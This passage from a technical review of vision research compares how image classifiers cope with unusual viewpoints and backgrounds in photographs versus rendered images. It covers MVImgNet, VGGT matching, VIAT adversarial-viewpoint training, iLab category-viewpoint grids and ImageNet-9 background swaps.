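| DINOv3 | 0.809 | 0.773 | 2.1% |
| DINO | 0.782 | 0.686 | 5.6% |
| DINOv2 | 0.763 | 0.728 | 2.7% |
| CLIP | 0.755 | 0.701 | 2.7% |
| TIPS | 0.667 | 0.462 | 11.5% |
| C-RADIOv2 | 0.653 | 0.506 | 9.7% |
| SigLIP2 | 0.564 | 0.481 | 5.5% |

Every model's score fell most between 15 and 30 degrees. The curves then flattened, and DINO and SigLIP2 recovered slightly at 90 degrees. There are six steps from 0 to 90 degrees, so CLIP can't have lost more than about 16% of its starting score in total, or DINOv3 more than about 13%, which is mild for a quarter-turn.

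Like the renders, this result shows performance falling as the view moves away from a familiar one. It doesn't confirm Abbas and Deny's finding that 90 degrees is especially bad for objects turned out of the image plane. In their test, 0 degrees was the upright pose that people usually photograph. Here it is wherever the person happened to start filming, so the curve measures how far the view is from a reference picture, not how unusual it is.

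The test is also easier than naming an object. The researchers divided the frames by angle and apparently not by object, so the same toy in the same room can appear in both the references and the test frames, and a model can find it by its colour. The researchers wonder whether the high scores for durians come from the curtains behind them. Toy cats, cows and dragons make up half of the roughly 4,300 objects. The researchers included only categories with at least one object filmed through the full 90 degrees, which ruled out laptops.

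Some low scores mostly reflect how the models were scored. The researchers found that the reference outlines for beds were often wrong, leaving out headboards or including the gap between two beds. Thin objects such as coat racks and guitar stands also scored badly, perhaps because a small error in the outline is a large share of their area.

A model that outlines objects well won't necessarily name them well. SigLIP2 has the lowest outlining score in the table when there are references every 30 degrees. Its predecessor SigLip, with a trained final layer, had the best result of the nine models in *Not all Views are Created Equal*, naming 99.10% of out-of-distribution CO3D frames correctly. The contrast isn't exact because the model versions differ, but it is large enough to rule out using the outline test to rank classifiers. The missing experiment is simply to run ordinary classifiers on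 the same frames and report top-1 accuracy in each of the seven angle bins.

### Matching two views of one object

A classifier can fail on an unusual view because it doesn't recognize the shape, or because it recognizes the shape but can't connect it to a name. Matching tests rule out the second cause because they don't use names. In *Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models*, Bonnen, Fu and colleagues (2024) showed people three pictures, two of them of the same object from different viewpoints, and asked which picture showed a different object. They collected 35,000 answers from over 500 people on about 2,000 sets of pictures.

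The researchers rescaled the scores so that 0% is chance and 100% is perfect. People scored 78%. The best model, the largest DINOv2, scored 44%. The largest CLIP scored 33%, and MAE was at chance. The largest DINOv2 has thirteen times as many parameters as the smallest one tested but scored only about 12 points higher.

Most of these pictures are renders. Three of the four sources contain computer-generated objects, including untextured grey furniture and chairs floating in front of mountains. Only the source that Bonnen and colleagues call "barense" contains colour photographs, which have a white background. But some of its pictures show greebles, invented shapes that psychologists use because nobody has a name for them, so only the familiar objects clearly count as photographs of real things.

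On the photographs, DINOv2 came close to the human score when the two objects differed in colour or other simple features. When the objects were similar and only the arrangement of their parts gave the answer, DINOv2 fell to chance, while people still did fairly well. The renders show the same split, with near-human scores in some conditions and chance in others, so the weakness isn't a product of the graphics. Scores aren't reported by angle, so we can't tell how much rotation it takes to cause the failure.

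A later model, VGGT, does about as well as people. It learned from sets of pictures of the same scene to predict where each camera was and how far away each pixel is, and it also estimates how confident it is in those distances. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) gave VGGT the three pictures in pairs and took the odd one out to be the picture whose pairs produced the lowest confidence, since two different objects have no matching surface points. VGGT scored 83.0% and people 78.9%, a difference that could easily be chance. DINOv2-Large scored 28.5%.

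VGGT uses DINOv2-Large to process each picture first. The information needed to match the views must therefore survive in DINOv2's features, even though comparing two of its embeddings directly doesn't reveal it. The method of comparison matters in general. In the 2024 test, Bonnen and colleagues trained a small classifier to judge whether two DINOv2-Large embeddings showed the same object, and it scored 40%. (The averages are not over quite the same groups of pictures, so not all of the difference between 28.5% and 40% is due to the method.)

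The claim that pretrained models can't handle a change of view is therefore too broad as of 2026, for renders as well as photographs. But VGGT compares pictures and doesn't label them, and nobody has shown that a classifier built on it would correctly label a chair seen from below.

### Viewpoints chosen to fool a classifier

The most dramatic rendered results come from searching for viewpoints that cause classifiers to fail. ViewFool (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) uses pictures of an object taken from many angles to build a neural radiance field (NeRF), a small network that can render the object from any camera position. It then searches for the positions at which a given classifier does worst.

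Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, turned the search into a way of training. Their method, VIAT, solves

$$\min_{W} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{p(v_i)} \Big[\mathbb{E}_{p(v_i)}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_W(R(v_i)), y_i)\big] + \lambda\, \mathcal{H}(p(v_i))\Big]$$

Here $f_W$ is the classifier with weights $W$, $R(v_i)$ is the picture of object $i$ from viewpoint $v_i$, $y_i$ is its label, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the classification loss. The inner part searches for a range of viewpoints $p(v_i)$ at which the loss is high. The entropy term $\mathcal{H}$ favors a wide range, so that the search doesn't settle on a single view. The outer part trains the classifier on pictures from those viewpoints, mixed with ordinary ImageNet photographs. ViewFool describes the high-loss viewpoints with a single cluster, while the improved search, GMVFool,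 uses up to 15, because the loss can be high from several sides of an object.

An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 85.60% on ImageNet photographs of 100 categories, but 8.98% on renders from viewpoints that GMVFool had found. Training with VIAT raised its score on such renders to 59.61%, and raised a vision transformer's score from 29.10% to 83.13%.

These scores come from the worst views that a search could find, so they are not comparable with an average over viewpoints. The worst-view scores discussed earlier have the same selection effect. Ruan and colleagues also tried random search, which fooled the ResNet-50 64.12% of the time, against 91.50% for ViewFool. For a stronger model, Swin-B, the figures were 19.88% and 73.85%. Most of Swin-B's failures therefore occur at viewpoints that one would seldom find by chance. The search also moves the camera closer, further away and sideways, so the angle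 is not the only thing that changes.

Part of the improvement comes from adapting to renders. The researchers also trained a ResNet-50 on renders from ordinary viewpoints only, such as hot dogs seen from the top. This can't have taught the model much about strange angles, yet its accuracy at the GMVFool viewpoints rose from 8.98% to 19.30%, a fifth of the gain from VIAT. For the vision transformer, the share was nearly a third. The MVImgNet experiment would need a similar comparison to show how much of its gain comes from adapting to phone video.

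Ruan and colleagues went on to test the same ResNet-50 on other collections, most of them photographic. This makes it possible to put the two sets of numbers side by side:

| Test pictures | Before | After training on random views | After VIAT | Gain from VIAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renders, GMVFool viewpoints | 8.98% | 33.52% | 59.61% | 50.6 points |
| ImageNet-V (pictures made with ViewFool) | 28.15% | 32.83% | 38.96% | 10.8 points |
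| MIRO | 57.41% | 58.78% | 65.86% | 8.5 points |
| *Objectron*, average of five categories | 70.9% | – | 73.2% | 2.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 35.92% | 36.02% | 37.39% | 1.5 points |
| CO3D | 64.68% | 64.90% | 66.04% | 1.4 points |
| OOWL | 51.41% | 51.24% | 52.13% | 0.7 points |

The gain was 50 points on renders but only one or two points on most of the photographs. Within *Objectron*, it ranged from 0.45 points for shoes to 5.51 for cameras. A likely explanation is that the photographs contain few of the bad viewpoints. The researchers present the *Objectron* result as a test on "real-world adversarial viewpoints", but the clips are everyday videos, not filmed to fool a classifier. If one frame in twenty showed a bad viewpoint, even classifying all of those frames correctly would raise the average by only about five points.

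But this seems to be only part of the explanation, because the gain was still only 10.8 points on ImageNet-V, which consists of computer-generated pictures from deliberately bad viewpoints. Much of what the model learned from VIAT must therefore be specific to VIAT's own renders, or to the viewpoints its search tends to find. The main test also used only one object per category, compared with nine in the training set, so the 59.61% is based on about 100 objects, however many pictures there were of each.

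Among the photographs, the gain is larger only on MIRO, which has 120 objects in 12 categories. This may be because MIRO covers more unusual angles, or because its pictures happen to look more like the renders.

Ruan and colleagues also built a benchmark, ImageNet-V+, from 100,000 renders at bad viewpoints. The best of 40 standard models scored 29.37% on it, and a vision transformer trained with VIAT scored 75.49%. This comparison is hardly fair, because the benchmark's 1,000 synthetic objects come from the same 100 categories and appear to be the objects used for VIAT. The transformer had seen nine tenths of the VIAT objects in training.

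Omniview-Tuning (2024), by much the same group, extends this work to models that connect pictures with text. *Not all Views are Created Equal* reports that Omniview-Tuning tested CLIP and BLIP and found that their robustness depends a lot on the viewpoints in their training data. That supports the familiar-view explanation, but a gain from such tuning on renders would need the same check on photographs as VIAT's gain.

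The direct test would be to photograph a real object from the viewpoints that the search found, but no one seems to have done this. An easier test is possible with *Objectron*, which records the object's orientation in every frame. Ruan and colleagues found that different objects in the same category have similar bad viewpoints, so a tester could take the bad region for rendered chairs and compare real chairs filmed from inside that region with those filmed from outside it.

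### What an ObjectNet score shows about viewpoint

A rise in ObjectNet scores usually can't show that a model has improved on viewpoint, even though ObjectNet is the one large collection of photographs in which many objects are not upright. A model can gain several points by recognizing objects better in cluttered kitchens, without getting any better at recognizing overturned chairs. VIAT's gain of 1.5 points could have come from better handling of clutter, although its training targeted viewpoint.

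Scores from different papers may not be comparable. The ResNet-50's 35.92% covers only the categories that ObjectNet shares with the 100 on which that model was trained. Barbu and colleagues reported a lower score, 29%, for ResNet-152, a larger network of the same type, but it had to pick from ImageNet's 1,000 labels. Testing models from 2025 and 2026 that match pictures with text involves further choices, such as how to word each label and whether to offer 113 names or all 313. Their training data may also include some of the test photographs, which have been online for years.

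A very high score is more informative than a moderate one. If a model is right on a share $a$ of all the pictures, and a share $q$ of the pictures show the object in an unusual rotation, then its accuracy on those pictures is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-a}{q}$$

If 80% of the pictures showed unusual rotations and a current model scored 90% overall, it would be right on at least 87.5% of the rotated objects, even if all its errors fell on them. Rotation could not then cause a 30-point drop in these photographs. With the same share of rotated pictures, the ResNet-50 that scored 36% could be right on as few as about 20% of the rotated objects, so even an 80-point drop would be possible.

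Anyone using a new model's ObjectNet score as evidence on viewpoint should first check whether the score is high enough for this limit to matter. If it isn't, only the rotation and viewpoint labels can provide that evidence. Even a high score doesn't show how the model handles pictures taken from below the object, because ObjectNet has none.

### Walking around an object and tipping it over

Abbas and Deny's rendered average combines two kinds of viewpoint change, and photographs cover the first much better than the second. In the first kind, the object stays upright while the camera moves around it or somewhat up and down. CO3D, MVImgNet and *Objectron* have thousands of objects filmed this way. Abbas and Deny found a drop of 5.2 points on CO3D compared with ordinary photographs, which suggests a modest effect. CLIP lost more, 10 points, on out-of-distribution CO3D frames, but these were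 a small group picked for being unstable. ObjectNet's viewpoint gap is similar, at 10 to 13 points after allowing for noise, though it compares the best and worst of three camera heights for each category.

The other kind of viewpoint change tips, rolls or overturns the object, or puts the camera beneath it. Alcorn and colleagues' footage of four objects shows that classifiers also fail on such views outside rendered images, and some CO3D frames appear upside down, but neither source gives a usable estimate of how often classifiers fail. The small drops in accuracy on walk-around videos don't provide one either, because a model that recognizes a chair from every side may still have learned that chairs have their legs at the bottom.

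Existing recordings of hand-held objects could provide the missing numbers without new photography. A tester could run a pretrained classifier on iCubWorld's recordings of rotation in the image plane and rotation in depth, and compare how much its accuracy varies. If rotation in depth lowers accuracy more, that would support the rendered finding that the worst poses are those that bring hidden surfaces into view. The iCubWorld recordings can't show the angle at which failures begin, but a tester can estimate it roughly from Toybox.

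The table compares the claims from rendered images with the results from photographs on the direction and size of the effect and the order of the angles or views.

| Rendered claim | Direction | Order | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls when the view of an upright object changes | Agrees | Partly. Outlines get worse with distance from the reference view, but nobody has reported labelling accuracy by angle | Probably smaller, at about 5 to 13 points in rather different comparisons |
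| Accuracy falls most when the object turns 90° out of the image plane | Untested for objects that are tipped over | Not confirmed. In MVImgNet the steepest fall is between 15° and 30° | Unknown |
| Views that hide the object's shape do more harm than other unstable views | Agrees | Agrees, for all nine models | About half as large for CLIP, similar with a trained final layer, but the photographs include obstructed objects |
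| Models match views of similar objects worse than people do | Agrees for models such as DINOv2, no longer true of VGGT | Not measured | Down to chance on some photographs, as on some renders |
| A search can find viewpoints at which accuracy is below 10% | Untested, since nobody has photographed objects from those viewpoints | Untested | Unknown |
| Training on those viewpoints repairs most of the loss | Agrees, but weakly | Not measured | Far smaller, mostly 1 or 2 points instead of 50 |

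Nobody has yet used photographs covering the same axes and angles to test the claim that pretrained classifiers lose 14.5 to 45.5 points. For yaw alone, the walk-around results make a loss of 30 points look unlikely. The rendered average may well combine a small loss for yaw with a much larger one for pitch and roll. Abbas and Deny's renders could settle this without photographs, because each render turns the object about only one axis.

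## Viewpoint in models trained on controlled images

When a pretrained model fails on a side view, it may have seen too few side views, or it may have seen many and learned little from them. To tell these explanations apart, some researchers train networks from scratch on images whose angles they chose. Two studies with several researchers in common did this with both photographs and renders. On both kinds of image, networks trained on a wider range of object and angle combinations did better on combinations they had never seen. The size of the improvement is much harder to compare between photographs and renders, because the photographs show toy vehicles and the renders show cars.

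### A grid with some cells held out

In *When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) arranged their images in a square grid, with a row for each category and a column for each viewpoint. Their photographs came from iLab-2M, a subset of about two million images from iLab-20M. They used six kinds of toy (bus, car, helicopter, monster truck, plane and tank) and six viewpoints, giving 36 cells. Their renders, called Biased-Cars, show five car models in a virtual city, with varying paint, backgrounds, lighting, clutter and distance. The viewpoints cover the quarter-circle from front to side in five bins of 18 degrees, giving 25 cells.

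The experiment has four steps:

1. Hold out one cell in every row and every column, and use those cells only for testing.
2. Choose some of the other cells for training, with equal numbers in each row and column.
3. Fill the chosen cells with a fixed total number of images, 70,000 for iLab and 3,400 for Biased-Cars, and train a network on them.
4. Repeat with more cells and a new network, keeping the total the same.

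Each held-out cell is an unseen combination of a category and a viewpoint that both occurred in training, but never together. For example, the training images may show tanks from the front and buses from the side, but no tank from the side.

The total number of training images is fixed, so each cell supplies fewer images as the number of cells grows. Each iLab cell supplies about 5,800 photographs when there are 12 training cells and about 2,300 when there are 30. A gain in accuracy with more cells therefore can't come from a larger training set.

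If training shows only two kinds of toy from each angle, the angle alone narrows six possible answers to two, and the held-out category is never one of them. A network that used the angle as a shortcut would do worse than guessing on the unseen combinations. With five kinds of toy at each angle, the angle rules out only one answer, so the shortcut helps little in training. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the network relying less on the angle, and not from it learning more about how tanks look.

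The printed scenery under each toy matches its category at every angle, which gives models a second shortcut. This would make unseen combinations of category and viewpoint look easier on iLab than they are.

It is also unclear which angle the iLab columns represent. Madan and colleagues call it azimuth, but papers on this collection disagree about whether azimuth refers to the turntable's rotation or the camera's position on the arch. If it refers to the arch, the photographs vary the camera's height above a toy, while the renders vary its position around a car.

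### More combinations in training

On both iLab and Biased-Cars, accuracy on the unseen combinations rose substantially as training covered more cells. Accuracy on new images from the training cells fell somewhat, presumably because each cell had fewer images and each category looked more varied. The rise appeared with five types of convolutional network, including ResNet-18 and Inception v3. Madan and colleagues published the curves without printed values, so the gains on photographs and renders can't be compared precisely. Their code and data are public, so anyone who needs exact figures could rerun the experiment.

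The curves also don't show the accuracy of object labels alone. The networks had to name both the category and the viewpoint, and the graphs combine the two accuracies as a geometric mean:

$$G = \sqrt{A_{\text{category}} \times A_{\text{viewpoint}}}$$

Suppose a network names 90% of the categories and 40% of the viewpoints correctly, for a combined score of 60%. If viewpoint accuracy rises to 54%, the combined score rises to about 70%, although the network recognizes no more objects. An appendix gives the two accuracies separately. Neither always rises steadily, which Madan and colleagues attribute to the random choice of cells. The separate category curve is the one to use for a tester interested in classifiers.

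Madan and colleagues tested whether more training cells help only because some of them are close to the held-out angle. They began with the cells nearest to the held-out ones and then added cells at increasing distances. Accuracy on the unseen combinations still rose, even though adding cells left fewer training images in the nearby ones.

In a video interview from the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, *When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations* (2022), Madan describes this result more strongly, as showing that varied but dissimilar views beat similar but less varied ones. The experiment supports the slightly narrower claim that adding distant views helps. The similar views stayed in the training set throughout, so the experiment doesn't show that distant views alone would do better than near ones.

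The pattern also appeared in UIUC 3D, a second set of photographs with eight categories and eight viewpoints. This is a useful check because the iLab result could depend on toys and printed scenery. But UIUC 3D is small, and Madan and colleagues could use only 1,700 training images. Accuracy on unseen combinations stayed low even when they trained on all 4,500 images outside the held-out cells. The UIUC 3D results therefore support the direction of the effect but provide little evidence of its size.

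In a further test that used only renders, the networks trained on cars seen between the front and the side had to name the same cars seen between the side and the back, angles absent from training. More varied training helped there too, and it also helped the networks judge the viewpoint of four new car models. There is no matching test on the iLab photographs, although one would be easy because the turntable turns through a full circle.

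### One network or two

Madan and colleagues compared two designs for learning both category and viewpoint. In the shared design, one network processes the image and splits only at the end, into a branch for category and a branch for viewpoint. The separate design uses two networks that share no layers. The shared design did as well or slightly better on new images of combinations seen in training. The separate design did much better on unseen combinations, in both the iLab photographs and the Biased-Cars renders.

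Size alone doesn't seem to explain the advantage of two separate networks, which have twice as many neurons as one. Doubling the width of the shared network hardly changed its score, and on Biased-Cars, a separate pair clearly beat a shared network with eight times as many neurons. Networks that split earlier scored in between, and accuracy on unseen combinations dropped steadily as the two tasks shared more layers. Learning one task before the other didn't remove the gap.

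The likely reason is that a shared network must use the same layers for two conflicting tasks. To name a tank from any side, the layers should discard information about the viewing angle, but to report the angle, they have to keep that information.

This finding carries over from renders to photographs more clearly than any other here, but it matters little for most classifiers. An ordinary classifier predicts only the category, so it already resembles the category network in a pair of separate networks. The finding matters to researchers who add viewpoint prediction to help with recognition, as Zhao and Itti did. Adding it could appear to help in a test on familiar combinations of category and viewpoint, even though the same network does worse on unseen ones.

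### What the neurons respond to

To explain these results, Madan and colleagues measured how each neuron in the last convolutional layer responds to the cells of the grid. Let $a_{ij}$ be the neuron's average activity for category $i$ at viewpoint $j$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $i^*$ be the category with the highest total. If $\hat{a}$ is the neuron's average activity for that category and $\bar{a}$ its average for all the others, then its selectivity and invariance are

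$$S = \frac{\hat{a} - \bar{a}}{\hat{a} + \bar{a}}, \qquad I = 1 - \left(\max_j a_{i^*j} - \min_j a_{i^*j}\right)$$

A specialization score combines selectivity and invariance as $\sqrt{S \times I}$, so a neuron needs both to score well. Suppose a neuron's activity is 1 for tanks seen from the side and 0 for everything else. Its selectivity is 1 because it responds only to tanks, but its invariance is 0 because it doesn't respond to a tank seen from the front, so its combined score is 0. A neuron whose activity is between 0.8 and 1 for tanks from every angle (0.9 on average) and 0.1 for other toys scores 0.8 on all three measures.

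The median specialization score rose as training covered more cells, and it was higher in separate networks than in shared ones, on both iLab and Biased-Cars. Here too, the values appear only in graphs. For Biased-Cars, the paper also plots selectivity and invariance separately. Invariance changed much more than selectivity, so the main difference was that neurons kept responding to the same car as the view changed. The paper doesn't include this breakdown for iLab, so it isn't known whether photographs produce the same pattern.

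The evidence is correlational, as Madan and colleagues acknowledge. Sakai, Sunagawa and colleagues found a correlation of 0.891 between a similar score and accuracy on unseen combinations (*Three approaches to facilitate DNN generalization to objects in out-of-distribution orientations*, 2021). But they pooled four datasets and three levels of training variety. Both quantities rise with variety, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other.

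A better test is whether training changes that raise the score also raise accuracy. Sakai and colleagues compared 36 modified training runs with ordinary ones. Accuracy rose in 23 of the 26 runs where the score rose, and in 6 of the 10 where it didn't. If the two were unrelated, a difference at least this large in the same direction would occur about 8% of the time.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues complicates the explanation. They showed Inception v3 a Toybox video of a rotating mug and recorded the 2,048 neurons in its last hidden layer. Some neurons stayed active throughout, some never responded, and some rose and fell as the handle came into view. They then switched off the neurons that varied most regularly with the rotation and tested the network on 100 ImageNet photographs of mugs. The network's score for "mug" fell much faster than when they switched off neurons at random. Neurons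 that change with the view therefore contribute substantially to recognizing a mug, at least in this pretrained network. Switching off the first 20 or so even slightly raised the network's score for "cup", presumably because those neurons mostly responded to the handle.

### Toy photographs against rendered cars

Sakai and colleagues ran a similar experiment on iLab photographs and on CarsCG, a new set of renders made with a video-game engine. They trained a ResNet-18 to predict only the category, which fits the question better than a combined score. Their other two datasets were images of handwritten digits in different positions and photographs of household goods in different light.

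When training included a low share of the combinations, accuracy on unseen combinations was 20 to 70 points lower than on familiar ones, depending on the dataset. (That range comes from the paper's text. The caption of the corresponding graph gives 40 to almost 80.) With a medium share, the drop was 10 to 50 points. With a high share, the drop was still more than 10 points for CarsCG and the household goods, and the paper mentions no such drop for iLab. The ranges cover all four datasets, so they can't be used to compare iLab with CarsCG.

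The two experiments differ in almost everything, not only in the type of image, so the fact that a drop remained on renders but not on toy photographs doesn't show that rendering exaggerates the problem. The last row of this table divides the number of training images by the number of combinations.

| | iLab photographs | CarsCG renders |
|---|---|---|
| What the network has to name | 6 kinds of toy vehicle | 10 car models |
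| Viewpoints | 6 | 10, at steps of 36° |
| Image size in pixels | 64 × 64 | 224 × 224 |
| Training images | 18,000 | 3,400 |
| Share of combinations in training (low, medium, high) | 2/6, 3/6, 5/6 | 2/10, 5/10, 9/10 |
| Training images per combination (low, medium, high) | 1,500, 1,000, 600 | 170, 68, 38 |

The difference in categories may matter most. A tank looks different from a bus at nearly any angle, even at 64 pixels. A Volkswagen Golf is harder to tell from a Toyota Yaris, and the details that distinguish them from the front may not be visible from behind. A network could therefore lose more accuracy on the cars even if both sets were photographs.

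iLab also has the advantage of more images. With a high share of combinations in training, the network was trained on about 600 photographs of each kind of toy at each angle, but only about 38 renders of each car at each angle. Those 38 renders were spread across three camera heights, ten paint colours, five locations and three times of day.

CarsCG has larger images than iLab, and a high share means 90% of the combinations in CarsCG, against 83% in iLab. Both differences favour CarsCG, but they evidently didn't make up for the other differences. There is no way to tell how much each one contributed.

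The way the networks learned also affects the size of the drop. Sakai and colleagues tried three changes:

- training for up to 1,000 passes through the data instead of 100
- adjusting batch normalization, a step that rescales the activity inside the network using running averages
- penalizing the network when two images of the same category produced different activity

All three raised accuracy on unseen CarsCG combinations at nearly every level, while the gains on iLab were relatively small. At least part of the CarsCG drop therefore came from the standard training settings, and better settings would reduce it without any change to the graphics.

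All these accuracies are probably a little too high, because Sakai and colleagues chose each method's settings by their scores on unseen combinations in a separate trial. Someone training a real system would have no images of those combinations to choose by. The five repeated trials varied the combinations in training but used the same cars, so the CarsCG result comes from only ten cars.

A tester could make a fairer comparison with existing images by training a network to tell apart ten of iLab's 160 toy cars, using 3,400 photographs at 224 pixels. The turntable has eight angles, close to the ten in CarsCG. If the photographs also produced a drop of more than 10 points, rendering would no longer be needed to explain it.

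### Angles that no category has shown

The grid tests new combinations of things seen in training. In *Viewpoint Diversity Improves Convolutional Neural Network Generalization and Robustness*, Luo and Müller (2025) instead tested angles from which the networks had seen no category in training. All their images are renders of 1,544 objects from the *Objaverse* library, in 32 categories, placed in four virtual scenes. They trained four ResNet-18 networks on about 185,000 images each, using a different range of camera movement for each network.

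| Camera range in training | Accuracy on familiar views | Accuracy on the new-view test |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed view | 99.3% | 15.6% |
| Narrow range | – | 28.9% |
| Wider range | – | 62.2% |
| All views | 93.0% | 90.3% |

A network trained on all views has no new views left, as Luo and Müller point out, so the 90.3% in the last row is accuracy on familiar views and isn't comparable with the other rows. Accuracy on new views rose from 15.6% to 62.2%, or 46.6 points.

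Every category in this design appears from the same angles, so a model cannot use the angle to predict the category, as it could in the grid. However, widening the training range also brings its edges closer to the test views, and the paper has no control like the one in which Madan and colleagues added increasingly distant angles. The 46.6 points therefore combine the benefit of more varied training views with the benefit of training on views closer to the test views.

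The 99.3% for the fixed view is probably inflated too. The size of the test sets matches ten new images of every object in every scene, so they probably show the same objects as the training set. If so, the test images would be near-copies of training images, because the camera was fixed except for a small random shift. Much of the drop to 15.6% may have occurred because the network had memorized pictures, which happens less easily with photographs of new objects.

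Luo and Müller also report that varied training makes networks more robust to corrupted images, such as blurred ones. Their figures support this only for new views, where the network trained on all views scored 34.4% on mildly corrupted images and the fixed-view network scored 7.6%. On views from its own training range, the all-views network scored 37.1% on such images, well below the fixed-view network's 62.7%. It had scored 93.0% on clean images, so it lost more than half its accuracy under mild corruption. Real photographs also contain blur and noise, so it would be unwise to assume that a network scoring 62.2% on new rendered views would score similarly on photographs.

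The closest test on photographs is in *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis*. It varies how many angles of MVImgNet objects a model has for reference, then tests the model at other angles. But the models were already trained, and their task was to outline the objects rather than name them, so the test can't show whether the benefit of varied training carries over to photographs.

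### More views or more objects

Training images can also be varied by showing more objects, which may be more effective than widening the range of angles. Wang and colleagues retrained the last layer of Inception v3 on Toybox images and tested it on ImageNet photographs of the same 12 categories. They first kept the training set at 1,100 images per category and changed how many different objects those images showed. The error rate was 60.63% with one object per category, 51.98% with two and 21.43% with 30.

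They then kept the number of objects at 12 per category and changed the number of images of each. The error rate was 33.0% with one image per object, 27.5% with ten and 24.8% with 40. The training set also grew, so even this modest gain may not come entirely from seeing more sides of each object. Together, the two experiments show that the number of objects mattered much more than the number of images of each. The network learned more from one image each of 12 mugs, and the same for the other categories, than from 1,100 images of two mugs.

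Borji and colleagues found the same on iLab. They compared two ways of picking a fixed number of training photographs of toy boats, buses, tanks and UFOs. One took images at random from all the toys, and the other took every angle, camera and light for one toy before moving to the next. Random selection worked better for naming the category and, to their surprise, for predicting the angle and the lighting.

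Neither study is a fair test of unusual views. ImageNet photographs mostly show objects from ordinary angles, so training on images of the underside of a mug is little help in classifying them. The pretrained network had also already learned eight of the 12 Toybox categories. The results do show that an experiment on viewpoint has to keep the number of objects constant. If one training set has both more angles and more objects, the extra objects could account for most of the gain.

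Borji and colleagues also ranked the factors in iLab. They trained a simple classifier to tell boats from tanks, using AlexNet features of 275 toy photographs in which only one factor varied, and tested it on ImageNet photographs. Varying the camera's position on the arch helped most, rotating the toy came second, and varying the lighting helped least. When they varied every factor except one, keeping the camera position fixed did the most harm.

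This order resembles the rendered result from Ibrahim and colleagues, in which pose mattered most and lamp colour least. However, they measured how much accuracy a network loses when a factor changes, while the iLab ranking measures which kind of variety in training best prepares a classifier for web photographs. The iLab ranking also comes from only two categories. Its rig has 11 camera positions but only five lighting conditions, so the factors didn't have an equal chance to add variety.

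A related experiment has the same problem. The classifier predicted the lighting condition from AlexNet's features with 100% accuracy, the rotation with 77% and the camera position with 62%. Borji and colleagues conclude that camera position is the most complex factor. They may be right, but camera position was harder to predict from the start, because guessing would be right only 9% of the time, compared with 20% for lighting.

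### Which findings repeat on photographs

Photographs support the first part of the claim from renders about varied training. As with renders, networks trained on more combinations of toy and angle do better on unseen combinations and somewhat worse on familiar ones. Separate networks also keep their advantage on photographs. The photographs come from two collections and the networks are of several types, so neither finding looks like an artifact of rendering.

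The photographs provide no usable figure for the size of the benefit. Ibrahim and colleagues found that showing most training objects in many poses removed most of the loss on renders. The iLab results suggest a similar effect, with no reported drop at the highest level of variety, but they come from small pictures of vehicles that are easy to tell apart. Luo and Müller's 46.6 points have no counterpart on photographs.

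In the renders by Ibrahim and colleagues, training on varied poses of some categories did not help with categories shown in only one pose. The grid can't be used to test this limit because it has the same number of angles for every category. It also holds out combinations rather than individual toys, so the same toy tank can appear from the front in training and from the side in the test. The claim from the renders is about new objects.

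One experiment on iLab could fill both gaps. A tester would train a network on buses, cars and helicopters from all eight turntable angles and on tanks, planes and monster trucks from only one, then test it on new toys from the second group at the other seven angles. The control would be a network trained on all six kinds of toy from that one angle. If the first network did no better than the control on the second group, the limit found with rendered images would hold on photographs.

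## Background

A new background can lower a classifier's accuracy for several reasons, and most published tests don't separate them. The new scene may suggest a different label, as when a polar bear is shown on grass. It may contain other objects that the classifier could name instead. If someone pasted the object in, its outline may look unnatural. Tests on photographs also show that background affects accuracy, but they don't confirm the loss of 22 to 26 points found on renders, because none so far changes only the background.

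### Scene, clutter and pasted edges

A scene effect arises when the kind of place predicts the label, so a classifier may miss a kettle in a bathroom even if the kettle is large and clear. Researchers usually mean this shortcut when they say that models rely on background.

Clutter makes an object harder to pick out even when the scene suggests the right label, as when a kettle in a kitchen is surrounded by pans, jars and a patterned tablecloth.

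The edge effect comes from image editing, which may leave a pasted object with a jagged outline, no shadow, or light from the wrong side. A real object in a real room has none of these faults, so any loss the faults cause is an artifact of synthesis.

| Pictures | Scene predicts the label | Clutter | Pasted edge | What else tends to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renders on photographed backgrounds | Possible, unless every training object had the same background | Depends on the photograph | Yes | Match between the light on the object and in the scene |
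| Cut-outs pasted onto photographs | Possible | Depends on the photograph | Yes | The same, plus the object's size relative to the scene |
| Real objects in front of printed backdrops | Possible | Flat, and often out of focus | No | Depth |
| Real objects in real rooms | Possible | Yes | No | Light, and often distance |

Ibrahim and colleagues used a single background in their training renders, so the models couldn't have learned to link scene and label from those renders, though they may have kept such links from earlier training on other pictures. The baseline renders also had pasted edges, so any edge effect that is the same on every background cancels out of the drop. The drop of 22 to 26 points therefore probably comes mostly from clutter and from surroundings the models hadn't seen in training.

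### What pasted cut-outs show

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, found a way to change the scene while keeping the edge. They sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, vehicle and fish, and called the result ImageNet-9. They then cut out each object and pasted it onto a background from another photograph. In the version called Mixed-Same, a bird appears on the background of another bird picture. In Mixed-Rand, the background comes from a random class. Both versions have pasted edges, so the difference between them measures the scene effect:

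$$\text{BG-gap} = A_{\text{Mixed-Same}} - A_{\text{Mixed-Rand}}$$

The drop from the original photographs to Mixed-Same is a rough estimate of the loss caused by the pasting itself. The last two columns of this table separate that loss from the rest of the total for two versions of the same network.

| ResNet-50 trained on | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Lost to pasting | Lost to the scene |
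|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 13.9 points | 6.0 points |
| The nine broad classes only | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 6.4 points | 14.3 points |

Both networks lost about 20 points in total, but for nearly opposite reasons. The network trained on all of ImageNet is more like the pretrained classifiers in the rendered tests, and 70% of its loss occurred even when the scene still fitted the object. Comparing only the original photographs with Mixed-Rand would have put the scene effect for this network at 20 points instead of 6.

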